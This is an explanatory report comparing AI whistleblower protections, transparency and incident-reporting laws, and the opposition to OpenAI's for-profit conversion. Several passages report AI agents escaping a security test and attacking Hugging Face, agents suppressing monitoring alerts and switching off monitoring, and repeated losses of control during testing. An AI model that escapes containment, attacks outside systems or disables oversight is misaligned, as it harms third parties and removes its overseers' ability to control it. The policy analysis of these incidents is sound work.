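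SB 53's definition of who may report is also narrow. An early draft, AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), protected all of a developer's employees, its corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with critical risks. The enacted version protects warnings of catastrophe only when they come from employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI writes that this might cover everyone who works on information security or only a few people on a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law applies only to companies that have trained a model above its computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI could identify two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, though newer models have probably brought in others.

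SB 53 gives employees strong procedural protections. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court for an order protecting her job while the case runs, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing. S. 1792 would instead require her to complain to the Department of Labor and wait up to 180 days for a decision before she could take her case to a federal jury. SB 53 also requires large developers in California to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

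### An engineer reports a model that can escape

Suppose an engineer finds that a model under test can break out of the sealed computer environment where the company keeps it. Her managers ignore her, so she writes to California's attorney general, and the company fires her before any harm has occurred. Sayidali and colleagues offer a similar example, prompted by the OpenAI model that escaped from a security test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

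California's older whistleblower law would probably not help a worker who fears that her company's model might break into another company's computers. The model has not done so, and she cannot easily name a law that her employer has violated.

Under SB 53, a worker must first show that she is one of the employees responsible for handling safety risks, which is easy if she runs the tests and harder if she maintains the servers. She must then show reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if the resulting harm could reach the law's threshold. A model that escaped and stole the answers to a test would not qualify, but one with advanced hacking skills might.

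SB 53 gives an employee a better argument for protection, one that does not depend on the number of casualties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company breaks the law if it skips a containment test that its framework commits it to, or if it makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. LawAI concludes that any employee, whatever her job, can then claim protection under the older whistleblower law for reporting the violation. Much of the whistleblower protection therefore comes from the transparency rules, and employees have fewer violations to report if their company promises little in its framework.

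S. 1792 would protect her better. She could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security without estimating the harm, she could do it as a contractor, and she could write to any member of Congress. Her most likely difficulty is that the bill protects reports of a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. Her managers ignored her, so she has a good case. If they had promised a review, the company could argue that it was responding. If the amendment really is nearly identical, it would produce the same result.

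In Europe, a worker would look for a breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure. The EU whistleblower directive covers breaches that have happened and those that are very likely. She may go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Her protection would come from a member state's employment law, so these rules offer little to an engineer in San Francisco.

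### Reports of discrimination and abuse of control

A data scientist might discover that her employer's hiring software rejects qualified Black applicants at a higher rate. SB 53's new chapter would not apply to her, because it does not define discrimination as a catastrophe. She could use the older law if she is an employee and reasonably believes that the software breaks civil rights law. S. 1792 protects reports of any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, and it would cover her even if she were a contractor. It does not limit "employer" to AI developers, so it would seem to apply to a bank or a hospital that uses such software.

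AI ethics advocates would therefore gain more from the federal bill than from SB 53, although the federal bill mentions neither bias nor civil rights. It would still not protect reports of violations of state law, even state laws written for AI, or reports of unfair treatment that is legal and does not endanger anyone's health or safety.

In the third case, an engineer learns that her company's leaders have secretly altered a model to favour their own interests, or are using an unreleased model to collect damaging material on the officials who regulate them. SB 53's definition of catastrophe does not cover a model that does what executives tell it to do for ends like these. LawAI makes the same point about cyberattacks directed by a human, whatever their scale. To be protected, the engineer would need evidence of an ordinary crime, a false statement or a breach of the company's framework.

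If a worker used the company's anonymous channel to accuse an officer or director, that person would not receive the quarterly reports, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes. But the accused person's colleagues would. LawAI adds that the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, which may be easy when only a small team can use the channel.

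Under S. 1792, she could take evidence of a federal crime straight to Congress. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress. If the executives had broken no federal law, she would have to argue that they had created a danger to national security or public safety and failed to deal with it. A court might accept that, but the bill's drafters plainly had leaks and accidents in mind rather than a seizure of power. This is a real weakness in whistleblower protection as a check on extreme concentration of power. Rose Hadshar argues in her 80,000 Hours article that leaders depend on people who can refuse, resign or talk, but neither SB 53's new chapter nor S. 1792 expressly protects an employee who refuses an order.

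### Who backed the federal bill, and where it stands

The federal bill owes much to a whistleblower movement older than the AI debate. Senator Grassley had championed whistleblower laws for decades, including part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements, and Grassley wrote to the company about them soon afterwards. He said he was concerned about what Congress gets to hear. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from telling the federal government, including Congress, what they know.

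Twenty-two organisations backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in a letter to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes them as whistleblower and AI groups and names the National Whistleblower Center. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) also lists the Government Accountability Project, another veteran whistleblower organisation, and the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied over catastrophic risk. The bill's sponsors include Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, both prominent critics of the large technology companies, and its House co-sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

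The bill has support from both parties but has not passed. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which skips debate and fails if one senator objects. Earlier that month, Rand Paul had objected to block a separate bill that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and The Legal 500 still described his bill as pending on 5 November.

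The defence bill offered a better chance, since Congress usually finishes it in December. The amendment proposed in the Senate becomes law only if the final text includes it, and it is unclear whether it does. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

### What critics would change

The most detailed criticism of the federal bill comes from people who want it to pass. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes amendments on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps AI employees raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. Three of the four authors also wrote the Tech Policy Press article, so the two pieces are not independent.

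They first object to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. The phrase is plausibly meant to give the company a chance to fix the problem before the government hears about it. The burden may also be lighter than they suggest. The bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation, and Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the worker need not prove that anyone broke the law. Still, removing the phrase would spare workers years of litigation over what it means.

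Gitau and colleagues also worry that the bill leaves some people unprotected. Independent organisations often test models before release, under agreements with the developer that may be unpaid. Their staff are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so the bill might not protect them from it. SB 53 also excludes them. The bill nominally covers workers on visas, but it does not address companies withdrawing sponsorship, which can force a worker to leave the country.

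The bill's compensation may also be too small. It provides double back pay, but courts disagree on whether that includes shares an employee has not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in shares or similar awards, so an engineer could win her case and recover much less than she lost. They propose including shares in the remedy and letting the government fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which is up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. California's labour commissioner can impose a $10,000 penalty, which LawAI calls meagre, though the employee can also sue.

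Another proposal, from Gitau and colleagues, is for the federal bill to presume, as California law does, that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This would make it easier to show why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

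Neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 would meet the demand by Kokotajlo and his co-signatories to be free to criticise their employers in public. Both protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, so an agreement could not stop a covered worker from going to the attorney general. But as far as these two texts go, the promise of silence that OpenAI once required could still bar a departing employee from talking to a reporter. SB 53's internal channel meets part of the letter's second demand, but it lacks the independent expert body that the letter also asked for.

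Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for letting employees go directly to the public. Public disclosure also carries a safety risk, since a warning that a model is poorly secured can help thieves find a target. The proposal excludes classified information, but employees would still have to judge whether publication does more good than harm.

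Even a fully protected report may achieve little, and the company could still release the model the employee warned about. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### Do such laws lead to more reports?

Nobody has yet published figures on how often employees use SB 53's protections. The law requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised report each year from January 2027. For now, the best evidence comes from corporate fraud, where whistleblower laws are older.

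In a 2010 paper, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, a larger share than either auditors or the SEC. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act lets whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the reward caused the difference.

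Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos ran a better test in 2021, using court decisions that made whistleblowing under the False Claims Act more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or the defendant settled in a higher share of them. This suggests the extra reports were not mostly frivolous.

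Under the SEC's programme, since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money. Tips rose from about 3,000 in the programme's first full year to more than 18,000 in 2023. The programme combined rewards with protection from retaliation and a rule, 21F-17, that forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, so the figures cannot show how much each part contributed. A tip is also not the same as a proven violation.

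Protection without rewards has a weaker record. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company, and Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries. Protections for AI workers could similarly leave out outside testers of AI models.

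S. 1792 offers no rewards, and it would be hard to add them for the reports that matter most to AI safety advocates. Under the SEC's program and the False Claims Act, whistleblowers receive a share of the money recovered from wrongdoers. A company that has created a danger without breaking any law owes nothing, so there would be no money to share. The studies of fraud are therefore only a rough guide, and they give more support to rewards than to the kind of protection the bill would provide. But protection may matter more to people who already want to speak, as Kokotajlo did, than to people who need an incentive.

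## What do transparency mandates require, and what have they brought to light?

Much of SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on what employers have publicly promised, so what companies must publish matters to their staff as well as to outsiders. Lawmakers differ widely on what companies should have to publish.

Advocates use the word "transparency" for two different things. AI ethics and anti-monopoly advocates mostly want to know whose work a company copied to build a model, what it paid the people who labelled the data, how it tested for bias, and how much electricity and water it used. AI safety advocates mostly want risk assessments, test results and reports of what has gone wrong. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the legislature's opening findings appeal to all three groups by crediting transparency with advancing "accountability, competition, and public trust", but nearly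 all the duties that follow concern safety.

### Data, workers and energy

The best measure of what companies disclose about how they make their models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from the sources of the model's data to its effects on users. They award a point only for specific information, and they publish their reasons.

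Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores disclosures strictly. The first 29 indicators cover data, labour, computing power and energy. OpenAI earned only one point on them, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI wrote that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, but the researchers gave no credit for this because it left the actual methods unclear. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the size of its dataset, the pay and location of its data workers, or the energy and water that training used.

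Some of these points are easy to earn. A company can get the point on training compute by reporting it to one significant figure, and the point on data workers by admitting that it does not know their conditions. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a weak excuse for not answering such questions.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, when the index covered ten companies. It rose to 58 in May 2024, with fourteen companies, and fell to about 40 in December 2025, with thirteen. Much of the rise came from a change in method, as the researchers began asking companies to submit reports and many disclosed things they had never published. Part of the later fall also came from changes in method, because the 2025 edition used more demanding indicators and a different set of companies. But those changes alone can't explain some of the drops, such as Meta's from 60 to 31 and the French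 developer Mistral's from 55 to 18. Voluntary disclosure therefore probably fell, though by less than the average score did.

IBM scored 95 in the same edition, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that such openness is possible, but not that OpenAI could match it without harming its business, because IBM sells to corporate customers who want to know what they are buying and does not compete to build the most powerful models.

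California's AB 2013 makes some of this information compulsory. Newsom signed it in September 2024, a year before SB 53, and it took effect on the same day, 1 January 2026. As the bill digest on CalMatters explains, it applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it reaches far more companies than SB 53 does. The developer must post a high-level summary of its training data, including:

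- the sources or owners of the datasets
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether it used synthetic data (data that another AI model generated)

Such a summary could supply a few of the answers that OpenAI left blank in the Stanford index. It would not reveal wages, energy use or bias test results, and because it need only be "high-level", a company could keep it quite vague.

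Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training data law three days before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because their contents are secret. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI also claimed the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

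The complaint about trade secrets has some merit. A list of sources that helps a novelist discover that a company copied her books also helps a rival assemble the same collection. Anti-monopoly advocates might welcome this because it would lower a barrier to competition, but a company that has paid for its data will see mandatory disclosure as confiscation. SB 53 avoids the problem by letting companies redact trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such clause.

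The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers must use an official template, in which they name large public datasets and list the biggest web domains from which they collected material. They must also document their energy use and their methods of detecting bias, but that information goes to regulators on request, not to the public.

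### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a company that heavily fine-tunes someone else's model could exceed the threshold. The fuller duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates.

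These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law requires the framework to address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does next, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. A company has to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic, but the law does not specify what the approach should be, so a weak one can meet the requirement.

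A company must review its framework every year and can also change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule the next day, and tell the public about the change four weeks later.

By the time a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They may include all this in the "system card" that leading companies already publish with a new model, and may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe the type of information removed and keep the full version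 for five years.

The state alone receives the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and it alone receives reports of critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

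A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also file reports. Like the summaries, these reports are exempt from public records law, although the office may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary from January 2027, so there are no official public figures yet from the first year of incident reporting.

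Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue, so a customer, rival or civil rights group that spots a violation has to persuade the attorney general to act.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

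New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any disclosures. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may prove the more important difference, since California gave oversight to an emergency agency with no history of supervising companies.

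Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53 in its last weeks. Auditors, unlike ordinary readers, can use internal records to check whether a company ran the tests it describes on its website.

In Europe, a code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other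 harms. Serious incidents include violations of fundamental rights, so a discriminatory system could trigger a report in Europe but not in California.

xAI signed the chapter on safety and declined to sign those on transparency and copyright. In Europe as in California, it has been readier to disclose how it handles catastrophic risk than what it trained on. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

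| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing | No duty to report | None of its own |
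| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training data; some safety summaries | Full frameworks and model reports; energy use; tests for bias in data | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a single violation, a company with revenue of $10 billion would risk a fine of up to $300 million in Europe and $1 million in California. The European Commission could not impose such fines on these developers until August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily it will do so. Congress may override the state laws before anybody finds out how they work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes California's choices in carrying out SB 53 as important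 for AI governance well beyond the state.

### Would SB 53 have caught the Hugging Face attack?

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's security test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Safety advocates had this kind of event in mind when they asked for incident reporting, but it is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report it.

Nobody died or was injured, which excludes two of the four kinds of incident. There is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, which almost certainly excludes a third, harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is deception of the developer. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls during an evaluation of their hacking skills rather than one designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that they exploited technical flaws and deceived nobody, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A stronger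 candidate for this fourth kind came to light in October. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, the public has no right to see the report.

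Another weakness is that the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and never endorsed SB 53, but in August 2026 it called SB 53 an "important foundation", as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. It proposed that the law require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that gets past another organisation's security and compromises its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. The proposal would close a gap in the law, but it would require little extra work from OpenAI, which already had little choice after the attack but to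 improve its monitoring.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is safe to release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had signed the August 2025 letter supporting SB 53, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by the framework for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

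OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

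The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company drafted the ambiguous sentence, chose the reading that let it release the model, and relied on tests it admitted were proxies. The law does not specify who should get the benefit of the doubt. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably protect OpenAI from that charge. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption, so the complaint would depend on what the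 framework required.

No court has settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Seven months later, critics of OpenAI were still describing the violation as a claim some people had made, and the state has announced no penalty. Still, the episode shows how SB 53 can help outsiders, since a small nonprofit was able to compare a company's published promise with its published safety report and make a specific accusation of lawbreaking.

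### Why companies may promise less

Three months after that dispute, in May 2026, OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's conversion, compared it with the Preparedness Framework and called it "watered-down". The group found several differences:

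- In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. The new document has no such commitment.
- The older document provides for outside parties to run evaluations and stress-test safeguards. In the new one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older document makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The new one does not.
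- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The new one applies largely to models that it releases.

This comparison comes from opponents of the company, but it cites both documents section by section, so readers can check it. The last difference is the most surprising because SB 53 requires frameworks to address internal use. A prosecutor might ask whether a document largely about released models meets that requirement.

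SB 53 may encourage companies to make vague commitments. Suppose one company promises independent tests before every release and skips them once, while another says that it may seek outside advice and never does. Only the first has broken the law, and it could owe $1 million, although the second company's models are no safer. Each firm promise adds legal risk, and SB 53 offers no legal benefit for promising more than the minimum. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considered that minimum low and described it to Nolan as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

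The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may not have caused OpenAI to write a weaker document. Large companies often write a narrow document for regulators and keep a more ambitious policy of their own, as Anthropic did when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the company paused some training and testing when a later model, Astra, approached the critical level for cybersecurity.

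OpenAI, however, had not updated the older document since April 2025, although it had committed in it to a review every year. The document leaves the safeguards for critical models to a later update, which was due before any model reached that level. OpenAI classed Astra as critical without having made that update, and had to work out the safeguards as it went along. This will not surprise ethics advocates who distrust voluntary commitments.

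Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by writing the most important commitments into law, as SB 1047 would have done. Audits would help less with this, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak promise will report that the company kept it. Still, California has begun to prepare for audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. These laws go some way to restoring the audit provisions that SB 53 lost, and they are not limited to catastrophic risk.

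### California sues on other grounds

California's main enforcement action against an AI developer does not depend on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI.

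Suing under the Unfair Competition Law makes sense because it covers deceptive practices as well as unlawful ones, so the state does not have to fit the attack into SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The state can also seek much more than a $1 million fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops models and to give up any profits from the practices he calls unsafe. The state could still use SB 53 in such a case, because an unlawful practice can include a breach of another statute.

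The most striking disclosure so far came from California's suit against OpenAI. The state says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had made public and more than outside researchers had found. The total does not show how serious each case was. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and provided mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

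OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It has published detailed technical reports on the attack and commissioned independent ones, which is more than SB 53 required. The state's allegations remain unproven.

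OpenAI's public promises are central to the case. The state alleges that the company assured the public that its tests had strict controls and constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts that argument, a company will not escape liability by keeping its firmer commitments out of its SB 53 filing, because a voluntary promise that misleads the public can also break the law. A cautious lawyer would then advise the company to say less everywhere, and only a law that specifies what companies must disclose could prevent that.

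## Who opposed OpenAI's for-profit conversion, and what did each group want?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their co-founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company moved in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control, AI ethics, anti-monopoly and AI safety advocates all objected, as did unions, charitable foundations and two commercial rivals. They wanted such different remedies that one coalition could have accepted a settlement that another considered the worst possible result.

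### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the conversion. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control by owning the entity that managed the subsidiary. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original stake for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

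Investors and employees also signed agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Most directors had to be independent. Any AGI that OpenAI built would belong to the nonprofit and not to Microsoft, the largest outside investor. The company's charter made an unusual promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

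In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors used their power over the company to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees backed him, many by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Within days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. OpenAI's lawyers later denied that money had motivated the staff. But *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, quotes a former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman as saying that people "had millions of dollars on the line" in a pending share sale. Public Citizen and a coalition of Californian nonprofits later cited the episode as evidence that the nonprofit could not really control the company.

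In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns with a stated public purpose. The PBC would control the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff to run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares to raise money on ordinary terms. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

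The change would have mattered most when profit and safety conflicted. The nonprofit's directors could turn down any amount of profit if the mission required it, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must give some weight to shareholders' returns. Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for balancing these interests wrongly. According to Lovely, legal scholars know of no case in which a court has held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public purpose.

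### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity's directors do not own its assets, which American courts generally treat as held in trust for the charity's stated purpose. Because the beneficiaries are the public, the state's attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states, Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware. A California bill, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion, but KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that the bill's author rewrote it to deal with aircraft liens. That left the decision to the attorneys general.

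Bonta's office had begun questioning OpenAI in December 2024, when one of his deputies wrote that OpenAI's articles of incorporation irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. According to The Markup (2025), the letter asked about the restructuring plan and the value of the assets, and requested a reply by 8 January.

Californian law is strict about what counts as the same charitable purpose. In a 1977 case, Queen of Angels Hospital wanted to stop running its hospital and spend its assets on medical clinics. The appeal court refused to allow this, and wrote that whether the new use was desirable was not the issue. School programmes are much further from the safe development of AGI than clinics are from a hospital, so the charity that OpenAI proposed in December 2024 faced a serious legal objection however rich it became.

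Most critics cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in the early 1990s and sold some of the shares to the public. The state intervened on behalf of the charity, and regulators required the company to give all of its nonprofit assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, to grant-making health foundations, according to Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, which cites a 2004 study of such conversions. One of those foundations, the California Endowment, signed a petition against OpenAI's plan three decades later. OpenAI recruited the foundation's former chief executive to a commission advising it on its charitable work.

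Blue Cross is a good precedent for making a company pay a charity in full, but it is less useful for deciding whether a charity should sell at all. Nobody thought investors would endanger the public by running a health insurer, and grants for health care served much the same purpose as the insurance had. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they thought it dangerous for investors to control AGI, and a grant-making foundation cannot do much about that danger once it has sold control of the company.

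### Two ways to ask for the charity's money

The consumer group Public Citizen was the earliest of the main critics to write to Bonta. In January 2024, months before the press reported a conversion plan, it argued that OpenAI no longer behaved as a nonprofit. That September, its co-president, Robert Weissman, calculated a minimum price for control of OpenAI. Buyers normally pay a premium of 20% to 30% of a company's value to gain control of it. Investors were then valuing OpenAI at $150 billion, so control alone was worth at least $30 billion. Weissman wanted the nonprofit to receive more than that because it would also lose its claim to profits above the cap.

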